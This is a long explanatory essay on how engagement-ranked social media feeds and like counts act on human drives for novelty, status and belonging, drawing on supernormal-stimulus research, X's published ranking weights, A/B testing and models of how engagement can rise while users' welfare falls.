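# Engagement-optimized feeds and counted social approval as automated search for weaknesses in human social drives

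## Feeds, approval counts and the social drives they act on

Social platforms such as TikTok, Instagram, Facebook and X make most of their money from advertising, so they earn more when people watch longer, react more often and come back sooner. This recorded behaviour, which includes watching, clicking, liking, commenting, sharing and returning, is usually called engagement. Platforms raise it largely through recommender systems, which are software that chooses and orders the items each user sees, and through the public counts of approval attached to people and posts. Many psychologists and biologists suspect that both act on motives much older than the technology, above all the desires for new information, for standing among others and for a secure place in a group. If they are right, it is puzzling how the software came to act on these motives, since nobody gave it a description of them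 and it has only the record of what people did.

An ordinary session on a short-video app includes all of these parts. A woman is waiting for a bus when her phone buzzes with a notification, a message the app sends while she is doing something else. It says that four people liked the clip she posted last night. She opens the app and checks the clip's total likes, each one a viewer's tap on a heart, and then her follower count, the number of accounts signed up to see her posts, which has risen by two to 212. A video is already playing. She did not search for it; the recommender system put it first in her ranked feed, a sequence of videos that the software orders separately for each user. She watches eleven seconds of a man restoring an axe, swipes to a video of a dog, taps the heart, and swipes again to a video of a stranger furious about a school board. After ten minutes she has watched nineteen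 videos without searching for any of them. The app has endless scroll, which means it loads more videos before she runs out, so the session will end only when she decides to stop or her bus arrives.

### How a cue comes apart from what it once indicated

When an animal makes a choice, it usually can't see what matters to its survival, such as the calories in a fruit or the loyalty of a companion. Its evolved drives therefore respond to cues, which are features of the world that once accompanied the benefit, as sweetness accompanied calories. A cue is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for something that matters but is hard to measure, and like any proxy it can occur without the thing it stands for. Natural selection tuned the response in a setting where cue and benefit occurred together often enough for it to be useful, not in one where somebody manufactures the cue alone. An animal in the second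 setting still responds to the cue because nothing in the animal checks for the benefit.

The Dutch ethologist Tinbergen (1948) drew on studies of birds and fish in *Social Releasers and the Experimental Method Required for Their Study*. He wrote that innate behaviour responds only to a few parts of a situation, which he called sign stimuli. One of his examples was David Lack's work on the English robin. Red feathers at breast height normally belong to a rival, and a male holding a territory attacked a bare tuft of them that an experimenter had mounted on a wire. The male ignored a complete stuffed young robin whose breast was still brown.

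Ethologists call an artificial cue that works better than the real thing a supernormal stimulus. In the famous example, a newly hatched herring gull chick pecks at the red spot on its parent's bill, and the parent brings up food. In 1950 Tinbergen and his colleague Perdeck showed chicks a series of model heads, each slightly altered, and counted the pecks. The chicks pecked most at a long, thin red rod with three white rings near the tip, which hardly resembled a head. Tinbergen and Perdeck did not test the difference statistically, but Ross-Smith (2009), in *Pecking Response in Lesser Black-backed Gull Chicks Larus fuscus*, did so for a closely related species. She showed 31 incubator-hatched chicks, about a day old on average, the rod, a card model of an adult head in profile and a card model of the head seen from below. In thirty seconds the chicks pecked the rod 21.7 times on average,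 the profile 17.1 times and the underside 16.2 times.

Ross-Smith included the underside to test Tinbergen and Perdeck's explanation that a chick crouching in the nest first sees the red spot from beneath, as a thin streak. The underside did no better than the profile, which gave little support to that explanation. She preferred the idea that the rod looks like food, since worms and small fish are often thin, reddish and banded, but could not rule out that the preference is an accident of how the chick's nervous system works. She also tested the rod's features separately. Adding white stripes to an ordinary model head raised the count from 10.4 pecks to 17.1, while doubling the bill's length or making it very thin made almost no difference. The parent's bill has no white stripes, so someone who studied it closely to improve on it would have had no reason to add them. Preferences of this kind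 can stay hidden until an animal happens to meet the stimulus that brings them out.

The results of the gull experiments are less tidy than retellings suggest. Chicks pecked most at rods of 3 to 4.5 millimetres and lost interest as the rods got thicker, so more of a cue is not always better. In another of Ross-Smith's experiments, chicks did not peck reliably more at the rod than at the plain head, perhaps because the other striking models on show had excited them generally. Hailman's *Pecking of Laughing Gull Chicks at Models of the Parental Head* found that laughing gull chicks did not clearly favour a long, thin bill over the standard one. Tinbergen's original counts for the colour of the bill spot, an experiment repeated in *Tinbergen revisited* (ten Cate, Bruins and colleagues, 2009), had more pecks going to a black spot than to a red one. The begging calls of cuckoo chicks are a textbook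 case of a supernormal stimulus in nature, but they do not work on every species. *Supernormal Stimulus Begging Calls of Brood‐Parasitic Nestlings Depress the Parental Care* (2025) reports that barn swallow parents did not bring more food when they heard the calls, and the males brought less. The effect is real, but it has to be shown for each stimulus and each species, and this applies equally to people and their phones.

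### Novelty, status and belonging

Of the drives that a feed might act on, the drive for novelty has the simplest explanation and the weakest evidence. In Scientific American's *Social Media Is Junk Food for Information Foragers*, the biologists Carl Bergstrom and Brandon Ogbunu argue that humans forage for information much as other animals forage for food. People do this alone by noticing patterns and experimenting, and together by watching, copying and gossiping. Those who learned more did better, so learning came to feel good for its own sake. The natural cue for such a drive is something new, such as an unfamiliar scene or a piece of news. For most of human history, new information was scarce and came from groups of at most a few hundred people, so an appetite for it without much of an upper limit would have done little harm. A ranked feed with endless scroll supplies the cue continuously,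 since the next item is nearly always one the user has not seen.

In an opinion article, Bergstrom and Ogbunu argue by analogy with sugar and fat, and they report no test of the evolutionary history. Few people would dispute that humans enjoy finding things out, but the evolutionary account does not settle whether people keep swiping because of that enjoyment or out of boredom or habit.

Status, meaning a person's standing in the eyes of a group, has a better-developed theory behind it, at least about why people pay attention to those who have it. A young hunter who wants to copy the best hunter in camp is badly placed to judge skill. Recognizing an expert takes some expertise, as *A Cultural Evolution Approach to Digital Media* (2016) points out, and a good week's hunting may be luck. When success is hard to judge directly, learners must rely on indirect signs of it, and *Formalising prestige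 bias* treats prestige as one of these. The young hunter can copy whoever the others watch, using their deference as a cue that used to indicate useful skill.

Follower counts and like totals turn that deference into a number. They also loosen its tie to skill, because a number can grow for reasons unrelated to whether someone is worth copying, and a user who sees only the number cannot tell. Brand, Heap and colleagues (2020) noted in *The emergence and adaptive use of prestige in an online social learning task* that few experiments had tested the idea that people learn by copying prestigious people, and their own experiment supported its main predictions. This is decent evidence that people use prestige as a guide today. The claim that they do so because it helped their ancestors is inferred from models of when such copying would help.

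But the woman at the bus stop was checking her own follower count, and wanting standing for oneself is different from deferring to others. The theory most often applied to this desire on platforms is about belonging. People who lived in groups were more likely to survive and raise children than people on their own, so losing one's place in a group was dangerous. In 1995 the psychologist Mark Leary and colleagues proposed sociometer theory, which holds that self-esteem is a gauge of social acceptance. Signs that others do not value one's company lower self-esteem, which feels bad and prompts the person to repair the relationship. On this view, people who seem to be chasing self-esteem are trying to avoid being devalued, much as a driver who worries about the fuel gauge is worried about fuel. *The Relentless Pursuit of Acceptance and Belonging* (Leary and Gabriel, 2022) covers how the same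 motive affects people's appearance, what they try to achieve and how far they conform.

The cue is any sign of being wanted, and a like is one that is easy to give and count. *Longitudinal effects of social media feedback on psychological distress in young adults* (2026) applies the theory this way, treating likes and kind comments as digitized signals of acceptance and few responses as a possible sign of neglect. A rival account, hierometer theory, ties self-regard to status instead. The two accounts are hard to separate on a platform because the same number of likes can mean both that people like you and that you rank above your friends.

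*Winners, Losers, Insiders, and Outsiders* (2016), which compares the two theories, finds good evidence that self-esteem rises and falls with how accepted people feel, but mixed evidence that it then motivates them to respond. When people imagine doing something, the self-esteem they expect to feel afterwards matches how they expect others to react. Experiments on rejection give less consistent results. *On Being Rejected*, a meta-analysis of 88 studies, finds that self-esteem falls by a substantial 0.70 standard deviations after rejection. *Rejection Elicits Emotional Reactions*, which pools 192 studies, finds that rejected people had the same self-esteem as people in a neutral condition, while accepted people had moderately more.

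Both results could hold if many of the experiments compared rejected people with accepted ones, because the gap would then come from a rise among the accepted people. That would fit the theory poorly, since a gauge that warns of exclusion should fall when exclusion happens. One that mostly rises with acceptance looks more like a reward than an alarm, though likes could still act on it, perhaps rather well. None of this evidence tests the evolutionary part of the claim, because a child who learned early that approval brings good things could grow up with the same gauge.

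### Biases in what people learn from others

In a 2023 review in *Trends in Cognitive Sciences*, the social psychologist William Brady and colleagues connected several of these ideas about social learning to the software that ranks feeds. As Northwestern University's *Social media algorithms exploit how we learn from our peers* summarizes it, they argue that people have a built-in bias toward information that is prestigious, in-group, moral or emotional, which they shorten to PRIME. Each bias was plausibly useful in small communities. Copying successful people saved effort, and learning from one's own group taught its members the shared norms they needed to get along. News about who had broken a rule let the community punish the offender and keep cooperation going, and emotionally charged news was likely to bear on the group's survival.

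People also click on what they are biased to learn from, so a recommender system that promotes whatever draws engagement will promote PRIME information, whether or not it is accurate or typical of what the group thinks, until it is far more common in the feed than in society. In Scientific American's *Social Media Algorithms Warp How People Learn from Each Other*, Brady calls the result functional misalignment, because social learning serves cooperation and problem-solving while the ranking serves engagement, and the two can work against each other without anyone intending harm. Prestige is especially vulnerable because it is easy to fake online. In-group information can turn into groupthink. Brady told Kellogg Insight, a magazine of Northwestern's business school, that users who keep seeing extreme views with many likes may conclude that those views are more common than they are.

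Experiments support part of this account. In the four pre-registered studies of *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning*, with 7,295 participants on a simulated platform, ranking by engagement filled feeds with in-group, moral and emotional political posts. Participants came to overestimate how normal such posts were, and that overestimate was associated with a greater intention to write more of them. Prestige was not among these kinds of content, so the studies support the account for three of its four kinds of information. Because they studied living people, they also cannot test the ancestral half of the account, which rests on a reasonable argument about what would have benefited our ancestors. Brady's own essay describes research on the whole topic as in its infancy.

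### Hand-designed lures and automated search

There are two quite different ways to arrive at a stimulus that works on a drive. One is the hand-designed lure, a stimulus or interface that a person builds to trigger a response they have in mind. The designer starts from an idea about a weakness and makes something to fit it. Tinbergen noted that pike hunt silvery things that move, and that a shining object pulled through the water is enough to set them off. A person making a metal spoon for anglers knows this and cuts the metal accordingly. Lidwell's *Supernormal stimuli*, a lesson from an online design course, teaches interface designers the same procedure, using the gull chicks as an example under the heading "designing with instincts in mind".

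An automated search tries many options, measures the responses and keeps what works, and it needs no explanation of why it works. For example, according to *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content* (2025), Twitter's ranking system in April 2023 predicted whether a user would engage with each tweet in any of ten ways, including retweeting, replying, watching an embedded video and lingering for at least two minutes. Such predictions are based on what users did with earlier tweets and need no category for outrage, prestige or loneliness. If people reply more to angry posts from their own side, the system can detect that pattern just as it detects an interest in football, and put more such posts near the top.

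Real cases often combine human design with selection by results. Tinbergen and Perdeck chose which features of the gull's head to vary, then measured which versions drew the most pecks. In the bus stop example, people had designed the heart, the follower count and the endless page, but no person chose to put the school-board video after the dog.

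## How a feed is ranked

The app chose the school-board video for the woman at the bus stop through a calculation it repeats for every user, many times a day. Companies keep some of the details secret, but the general method is public. In *Understanding Social Media Recommendation Algorithms*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan (2023) argues that the large platforms' systems are far more alike than different, and that most of the companies discuss them fairly openly at conferences. X, formerly Twitter, made an unusually detailed disclosure in August 2026, when it published the working code of its For You feed and the numerical settings that determine how much each factor counts.

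### Gathering candidates

A platform holds far too many posts to examine each one for each user every time a feed loads, so the software first makes a quick, rough selection of candidates. According to the description X (2026) published in May, its candidates come from two main sources. A component called Thunder keeps recent posts in memory and supplies those from accounts the user follows. Another, called Phoenix, looks for promising posts from all other accounts. Phoenix represents each post as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and the user with her recent activity as another list of the same length. The numbers in both lists come from training. Phoenix multiplies the two lists entry by entry, adds up the products and retrieves the posts with the highest totals.

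The system then looks up details of each post, such as its author and the length of any video, and removes duplicates, posts the user has already seen, and posts that come from blocked accounts or contain muted words. The blog post *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, whose writer read the August code with the help of AI, reports that a request gathers a few thousand candidates, of which 50 remain after scoring and 35 reach the screen. The extra 15 replace any posts that a later check may remove for spam, violence or similar problems.

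### Predicting and scoring

A more compute-intensive model estimates what the user would do on seeing each candidate post. X uses a transformer, the kind of neural network behind chatbots, adapted from the Grok language model. It takes in the user's history of likes, replies and shares and estimates the probability of each of many actions, such as liking the post, replying, reposting it, or following, muting, blocking or reporting the author. Twitter's 2023 system predicted ten actions, while the August 2026 code predicts about sixty things, including how many seconds the user will spend looking at the post. According to Narayanan, most such models base their predictions on how similar users responded to similar posts.

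Sixty numbers per post do not give an order, so the next step reduces them to one. The usual formula is a weighted sum:

score = Σₖ wₖ pₖ

Here pₖ is the model's predicted probability that this user takes action k on this post, and wₖ is the weight of that action. People choose the weights and enter them in a settings file.

An invented example shows how much the weights matter. A like has weight 1 and a comment has weight 10. For post A, the model predicts a 0.20 chance of a like and a 0.01 chance of a comment. For post B, it predicts a 0.05 chance of a like and a 0.04 chance of a comment.

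Score of A = 1 × 0.20 + 10 × 0.01 = 0.30

Score of B = 1 × 0.05 + 10 × 0.04 = 0.45

Post B ranks first, although the user is four times as likely to like post A. If comments had a weight of 5, the posts would tie at 0.25, and at any lower weight post A would rank first. An engineer who cuts the weight from 10 to 4 therefore reverses the order of these two posts, and of every similar pair on the platform, without looking at any of them.

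Antipov (2026), in *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз*, an article for the Russian site SecurityLab, lists the weights in X's August release. These are some of them:

| Predicted action | Weight |
|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 |
| Repost | 1 |
| Follow the author | 4 |
| Reply | 5 |
| Share by copying the link | 20 |
| Block the author | −31.2 |
| Tap "Not interested" | −43.2 |
| Mute the author | −58.8 |
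| Report the post | −234 |

The weights multiply the chance that this particular viewer will do something, not a count of what other people did. The day after the release, X's developers added a note to the code to correct readers who had divided 234 by 0.5 and concluded that one report cancels 468 likes. Reports are, on average, more than a thousand times less likely than likes, so they would hardly affect the score without a very large weight.

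X weights likes and replies 1 to 10, the same ratio that the invented example uses for likes and comments. Post B would therefore win on X too, by 0.225 to 0.15. But suppose the model also predicts a 0.005 chance that the user will tap "Not interested" on post B. That takes 0.216 off post B's score and leaves 0.009, far below post A's 0.15. So the weighted sum can also lower the rank of posts that annoy people, at least when the annoyance is of a kind that they report.

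People used to do much more of this by hand. In 2010 Facebook ranked posts with a formula called EdgeRank, which combined the user's closeness to the poster, a weight for the type of item and the item's age. According to Narayanan, engineers set the type weights themselves, for example putting photos above text, and even closeness was measured with a handwritten formula. Machine learning now predicts which kinds of post a given user responds to. People still set the weights on actions, and Facebook's change to them in 2018 is the best-known example of how large an effect changing a few weights can have.

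### Re-ordering the list

If X ranked posts strictly by score, one prolific account that the woman often responds to could fill her screen. X therefore lowers the score of each further post by the same author. The second keeps 62.5% of its score, the third 43.75%, and so on towards a floor of 25%. Posts from accounts she does not follow keep 75%, and so do replies and reposts by accounts she does follow. A further step lowers the scores of posts that resemble others already chosen. Variety makes the feed more pleasant and also limits the effect of wrong predictions about what she wants just now.

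After ranking, X applies a separate set of visibility rules, which are stricter for strangers' posts than for posts from accounts the user follows. When recommending strangers' posts, X accepts that a spam filter strict enough to catch nearly all spam will also remove some innocent posts. It does not accept that error for posts from followed accounts, because the user asked to receive them. The ad-placement software may then move posts again so that no ad appears beside something the advertiser would object to.

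X wrote in its May description that it had "eliminated every single hand-engineered feature and most heuristics". That may be true of the model that predicts responses, but people still chose much of the system around it, including the 62.5%, the 75% and every number in the table above.

### Logging the response and retraining

When the posts appear, the system records what the user does. Some of these actions are explicit signals, or deliberate feedback, such as a like or a tap on "Not interested". Far more are implicit signals, which the user never meant as feedback, such as how long she watched before swiping. Narayanan quotes a 2016 paper in which YouTube's researchers explained that they trained their model on completed watches rather than the thumbs-up button or surveys because they had orders of magnitude more data on watches. He also calculates that someone who uses TikTok for an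 hour a day over four years, and skips half of the videos, leaves records on more than half a million videos.

People pay more attention to posts near the top, so a like on the first post is weaker evidence of their taste than a like on the tenth. The software has to separate the effect of position from the effect of taste before the records are useful. Training then compares the model's predictions with what users did and adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the error. How soon this happens depends on the platform. In 2022 engineers at ByteDance, which developed TikTok, described a system called Monolith that trains continuously on incoming actions and passes the updates to the live model within minutes. Even without retraining, a feed can respond quickly if the model takes the user's latest actions as input, as X's does. X's feed does not always respond at once, because a refresh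 within three minutes may draw on the same pool of scored posts.

### Learned descriptions of people and posts

The least visible part of a feed's automated search happens during training, when the software looks for numbers that describe users and posts well enough to predict what users will do.

Narayanan explains feed ranking through matrix factorization, a method made famous by a Netflix contest. In 2006 Netflix published 100 million film ratings by half a million customers and offered a million dollars for better predictions, and the leading entries used this method. It starts with a table that has a row for each user and a column for each film, mostly empty because most users have seen only a small share of the films. It then looks for a modest number of hidden attributes. It scores each film on each attribute and each user on how much they like that attribute, so that the scores together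 reproduce the known ratings. The same scores predict the missing ratings. In Narayanan's toy example, some videos are funny and some are informative, and the method recovers both attributes from the ratings alone. Given enough real data, it finds film genres without being given any genre information. Social platforms have too many posts for this exact method and now mostly use neural networks to learn embeddings, but the attributes are still learned from users' behaviour.

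The software can infer user attributes that the company never asked about. Some Black Netflix customers complained that the service chose thumbnails to match their race, showing them a film's minor Black characters. Netflix replied that it does not ask customers for their race. Narayanan points out that both sides could be right, because viewing habits differ enough between groups for the software to approximate race from them.

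A susceptibility, meaning a tendency to respond to a kind of content more than one would endorse on reflection, could enter the model in the same way. Suppose some users reliably stop for videos of strangers being humiliated and later wish they hadn't. Training will favour numbers that predict the stopping. If the data contain no trace of this regret, those numbers will not differ in kind from the ones for users who enjoy watching videos of axe restoration.

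That follows from how the method works, but it does not show how often feeds do this or how well. The predictions are less accurate than their reputation suggests. By Narayanan's figures, users on most platforms engage with fewer than 1% of the posts recommended to them, and even on TikTok the figure is only a little over 5%. He thinks the systems are much better at finding what works on large numbers of people than at predicting how any one person will respond. His example of an unplanned discovery is the surprisingly frequent use of pictures of earwax and toenail fungus in advertisements. So few people click on any advertisement that if one viewer in a thousand clicks out of morbid curiosity, the software counts it as a success, and viewers who are disgusted do not count against it. Narayanan infers this from how the systems work, without company records to confirm it, but it is more plausible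 than advertisers having planned to disgust people. He adds that advertisers have since learned to exploit the effect.

### Exploration

A ranking model can learn only from posts that somebody saw. If the system always shows the posts it predicts will do best, which is called exploitation, it may never collect evidence that a user would have loved something else. Exploration means showing posts whose performance is uncertain in order to learn about them, even though some will do poorly.

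Suppose one post has 150 likes from 1,000 viewings and a new one has 1 like from 5. The new post has the higher rate, 20% against 15%, but five viewings are almost no evidence. Statisticians call choosing which post to show a multi-armed bandit problem, after a gambler facing a row of slot machines with unknown payouts. One solution is to draw a random value for each post from the range of like rates that its record makes plausible, then show the post with the highest draw. The new post's range is wide, so it will sometimes win. The range narrows as viewings accumulate, and people's responses then determine whether the post keeps its place.

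X's August code contains a bandit of this kind, but *A Like Is Worth 0.5* reports that it was switched off by default. X instead used a simpler method, which could lift one post with fewer than 1,000 views, from an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, to around fifteenth or sixteenth place in the feed. In *X AI ALGORITHM UPDATE*, a user's AI-assisted reading of X's later releases, Mick puts the follower limit in the newest version at 50,000 and finds that X now tests such posts only on people who read the language they are written in. The software picks the post, but staff decided that there should be one such place, how far down to put it and who qualifies. According to Narayanan, TikTok puts more emphasis on exploration than most platforms do.

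### A/B tests

Staff do their part of the search mainly through A/B tests, which give randomly chosen users different versions of a system and compare how those users behave. An engineer might suspect that comments should have a weight of 12 instead of 10. The company tries the new weight on a small random group for a few weeks and keeps it if that group watches more or comes back more often than everyone else, even if nobody can explain why. Software assigns the users and counts the results, and contextual bandits, which take the user's situation into account, can automate some of the adjusting. But staff choose what to test, which measure decides the winner, and how much harm to other measures they will accept.

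The method can miss some effects. Most tests are short, because a company that changes its product every week can't wait six months for each result, though platforms do run a few important tests for longer. Comparing the groups also works only if one user's behaviour does not depend on which version other users have. If a change made public debate nastier for everybody, both groups would suffer and the comparison would show no difference.

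The weights change often. NYU CSMaP's *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm* reported that a reply was worth 27 retweets in the version Twitter published in 2023. In August 2026 it was worth five. By Mick's reading, the weight on "Not interested" then went from −43.2 to −55.72 in four steps by about the start of December. The weight on a like had risen proportionally more, from 0.5 to 0.708, so the penalty shrank relative to likes, and a predicted "Not interested" went from outweighing 86 predicted likes to outweighing 79.

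Some changes look more like decisions about what the feed should be for. *X boosts the posts of users' mutuals* (Hutchinson, 2026) reports that in July 2026 X began to favour posts between accounts that follow each other, a change Hutchinson thought should not have been needed. The August code does this by adding 15 to the reply weight for original posts by these accounts, raising it from 5 to 20. The boost therefore helps these posts mostly when the model predicts a reply.

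Facebook, like X, wrote a preference for friends into its formula by hand. Narayanan asked why this was necessary in a system that learns what each user responds to. His explanation was that the engineers were deliberately working against short-term engagement, in the hope of longer-term satisfaction that the model could not measure. X may have had a similar reason. Staff can also change what the model tries to predict. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Changes X Algorithm Again To Focus on Read Time* (2026) reported in October that X was developing models to better predict viewing time and whether users finish reading.

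### Generative recommenders and longer horizons

The newest systems learn more of the pipeline through training. The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes one from Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company. OneRec replaces the older chain of models, each passing candidates to the next, with a single model that generates recommendations directly from the user's history. According to *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* (2025), it generates a whole list at once instead of scoring posts separately, so it can account for how the items go together, and it costs about a tenth as much to run as the chain of models. *OneMall* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a related system for Kuaishou's shopping pages, which converts products and videos into tokens and produces recommendations token by token, much as a language model produces text. The system serves more than 400 million people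 a day.

Kuaishou judged OneRec largely by how much time people spent in its apps. When OneRec handled a quarter of the requests on the company's two main apps, total time spent rose by 0.54% on one and 1.24% on the other. These gains are small for a complete rebuild, but at this scale even half a percent amounts to a huge number of hours.

Both systems use reinforcement learning or something close to it, and this raises the matter of how far ahead a feed looks. A model that predicts the next response treats every showing as a separate event. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns which actions bring more reward by acting and observing the results, can also credit an item with what comes after it. The usual quantity to increase is

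r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

where r₀ is the immediate reward, r₁ the reward one step later, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much the future counts. Imagine one video that holds the woman for 30 seconds, after which she closes the app, and another that holds her for 20 seconds and leads to three more videos of 20 seconds each. A model of immediate watch time prefers the first, by 30 to 20. With γ at 0.9 the second is worth about 69 and wins easily. Only the longer calculation gives credit for effects on the user's later behaviour, which is why it matters to the debate about whether feeds learn to change people.

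However, a system can use reinforcement learning without optimizing for long-term results. In OneMall, the reward comes from the ranking model, so the part that retrieves products learns to fetch what the ranking model already rates highly, and it accounts for effects no further ahead than that model does. *A Survey on Generative Recommendation* describes OneRec as training on pairs of better and worse outputs, which it builds with the help of a reward model. This technique, which comes from chatbot training, can improve a list as a whole, but only over the minutes a user spends on that list.

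Platforms disclose too little to show how many feeds optimize for anything beyond a user's immediate response. Narayanan wrote in 2023 that almost every social platform ranked mainly by predicted engagement from moment to moment, and X's published score is still a sum over immediate actions. Google researchers reported live tests of reinforcement learning on YouTube in 2019, but in 2025 the *OneRec Technical Report* still described such techniques as previously difficult to apply to recommendation. Predicting the next response is probably still the norm, with reinforcement learning a growing exception, and none of these descriptions shows a model trained on effects over weeks or months. Staff can still select a feed for its effect over a month by running A/B tests and keeping whichever weights bring more people back in that time, even if the model predicts only the next response.

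## Why engagement can rise while the user is worse off

Ranking models and A/B tests use records of what people do. Treating those records as evidence of what people want assumes that people's choices show their preferences, an idea called revealed preference that the economist Paul Samuelson put forward in 1938. The assumption is often sensible, since someone who watches every axe restoration video to the end probably likes them.

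*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) starts with a party guest who eats nearly a whole bowl of potato chips without noticing. The host might conclude that the guest loves chips and refill the bowl, while the guest is hoping somebody will move it out of reach. If the bowl had held salad, refilling it would probably have been right. The paper presents a small mathematical model of the same problem in a feed, which shows how a platform can lengthen its users' sessions step by step while the users get less and less out of them.

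### The model

The model divides the user into an impulsive self and a reflective self. With probability p, an item appeals to the impulsive self, and the user goes on to the next item without considering whether to stop. Kleinberg and colleagues call p the content's moreishness, after the British word for food that makes you want more. When an item does not appeal to the impulsive self, the reflective self decides whether to continue. It gains an average value v from each item while it is interested, and after each item it stays interested with probability q. W is the value of spending the time each item takes on something else. It is small for the woman at the bus stop and larger at midnight, when she could be asleep.

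Her session has two phases. She begins interested, and because the chance of losing interest after any item is 1 − q, this phase lasts 1/(1 − q) items on average. Each of them leaves her better off by v − W. Then she has had enough, but she keeps going for as long as one item after another catches the impulsive self, which takes another p/(1 − p) items on average. She gains nothing from these and loses W on each. Adding the phases together gives

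expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Utility here means how much better off the user is, in her reflective self's judgement, than if she had not opened the app. Her reflective self also decides whether to open it, and correctly predicts how sessions turn out on average. If the expected utility is negative, she stays away, and engagement and utility are both zero.

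With W = 1, v = 2 and q = 0.9, the formulas give these results:

| Moreishness p | Average session length | User's utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 11 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 14 | 6 |
| 10/11 | 20 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0 (she stays away) | 0 |

### Maximizing session length

A platform can't set p directly, but it can change p by changing the mix of posts. In the model, a feed that takes half its items from a source with a p of 0.9 and half from a source with a p of 0.5 has a p of 0.7. Changing the weights in a ranking formula could shift the mix in this way without anybody intending it. If an A/B test compared a feed at p = 0.8 with one at p = 0, sessions would be 40% longer at p = 0.8. Staff who judged by session length would adopt the change, even though it would make the app worth 40% less to its users.

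Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the platform can vary only p, maximizing engagement leaves the user with a utility of exactly zero. The length formula contains p only in the term p/(1 − p), which grows with p. So as long as the user still gains something from her visits, the platform can lengthen them by raising p a little more, and sessions are longest when her gain reaches zero. In the example, this happens at p = 10/11, where the ten items she did not want cancel the benefit of the ten she did.

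If p rises further, her expected utility turns negative and she stops coming, so her average session length drops from 20 to zero. Staff watching that number would have seen it improve steadily until she left. The researchers compare this with heavy users who quit "cold turkey", publicly announcing that they are deleting their accounts. The model also accounts for people who avoid an app but spend hours on it once they open it. Real users differ in what else they could do with their time, so they would reach their limits at different points, and a platform would probably see a small but growing number of users leave before any collapse.

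### When longer sessions are good for the user

Suppose p stays at zero and the platform finds content that holds the reflective self's interest for longer, which raises q from 0.9 to 0.95. Sessions again grow from 10 items to 20, but the user's utility also doubles, from 10 to 20. If p is always zero and every item is equally valuable, longer sessions always mean better-off users, so the platform can correctly infer users' preferences from their behavior.

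An average session of 20 items can therefore give the user a utility of 20 or zero. Recording every session's length would not solve the problem, because length does not depend on the value of an item, and p and q have interchangeable effects on it. A feed with q = 0.9 and p = 0.8 produces the same distribution of session lengths as one with q = 0.8 and p = 0.9. If each item is worth 3, a session on the first feed is worth 16 to the user and a session on the second is worth 1.

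Real platforms record more than session length, and surveys or return visits might distinguish the cases. Return visits also need careful interpretation. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that users came back sooner after longer sessions, but that heavy, shallow browsing was often a misleading sign of whether they would stay long term.

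Moreish content is often also better content. Kleinberg and colleagues model this by letting v rise with p. If v = 2 + p in the example, the user's utility climbs from 10 to about 14.7 as p goes from zero to 0.68, and sessions lengthen from 10 items to about 12. Up to that point, maximizing engagement also benefits the user. Beyond it her utility falls, reaching zero at a p of about 0.95, when sessions average between 29 and 30 items. A company whose early gains in engagement did make users happier could easily keep relying on the measure after further gains had begun to make them worse off.

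Engagement can be a poor guide to utility even for a user with no impulsive self, if content takes longer to deliver less. One example is a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. With p at zero, raising q to 0.95 and lowering v to 1.4 doubles the session to 20 items but cuts utility from 10 to 8. The researchers prove that when the most engaging content isn't the best for the user, it is either more moreish than the best content or holds her interest longer at a lower value per item. They also prove that engagement is a good guide when no content is very moreish and all content has about the same value. If every item is worth 2 and p never exceeds 0.05, choosing the most engaging content lowers her utility by at most about 0.11 per session. Whether a real feed is near these conditions is an empirical question.

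### A platform that means well

The platform in the model earns nothing from advertising and tries only to make its users as well off as possible. It fails because it cannot observe utility and uses session length to measure it instead. A charity that wrote a browser plugin to re-rank people's feeds for their benefit would make the same mistake if it could observe only their behaviour.

*The Inversion Problem* (Kleinberg et al., 2023) describes an imaginary smart pantry that restocks itself according to what its owner eats. The manufacturer profits only if the owner likes the pantry enough to buy another or recommend it. The owner has a weakness for Doritos and has managed it by keeping just a few small bags in the house. The pantry detects that Doritos always get eaten and orders large bags, then more large bags. It has learned to predict what the owner will eat, which is different from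 what the owner wants to eat, and more data of the same kind would only improve its predictions of what gets eaten.

Commercial motives can also produce this gap. *A Model of Harmful Yet Engaging Content on Social Media* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and Stalinski, 2024) describes how a platform funded by advertising can profit from showing users harmful content if that content goes along with more time on the platform. In the model, harmful content lowers what users will pay for a subscription, so switching to subscriptions removes this incentive unless users are there mainly because other people are. Both accounts could be true of one company. But if Kleinberg and colleagues are right, replacing advertisements with subscriptions would not be enough, because the company would still have to work out what its subscribers wanted.

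### Functional misalignment

The model leaves open whether a search for engagement will tend to find content with a high q or a high p. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) gives a reason to expect a high p. Fast, emotional reactions are more immediate, more frequent and more similar across people than considered judgements, so behavioural records contain more of them and software can predict them more easily. Software that improves by predicting behaviour will then mostly improve at predicting these reactions. Lerman calls the result functional misalignment, a systematic mismatch between the software's skill at predicting observable behaviour and the human goals those predictions are supposed to serve. Brady used the same term for a narrower conflict, between engagement ranking and the purposes of social learning.

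Lerman describes two more mechanisms. First, the feed influences what people do, and their behavior becomes the next training data, so small early differences can grow. Second, across millions of users, these loops could produce effects such as polarization that no single recommendation would cause. She concludes that neither more data nor better predictions will help, since a system that predicted engagement perfectly would still be optimizing for the wrong thing.

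Lerman proposes a framework and a research agenda but does not test the framework. It attributes polarization, eating disorders and unreliable popularity rankings to one cause, which is an ambitious claim given that researchers still dispute how much social media contributes to some of these problems.

*Automating Automaticity* (Agan, Davenport and colleagues, 2023) partly tested the claim about fast reactions. Participants chose among films recommended by strangers, whose names marked them as members of the participant's own group or of another. Participants favoured their own group more when they were rushed, and a recommender system trained on the rushed choices was more biased than one trained on unhurried choices. An audit of Facebook in the United States then found that News Feed, which learns from quick scrolling, ranked friends' posts lower when the friend was of another race, even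 after adjusting for how much users said they wanted to see each post. The audit detected no such bias in People You May Know, which learns from the slower decision of whom to befriend. The pattern was the same between Hindus and Muslims in India.

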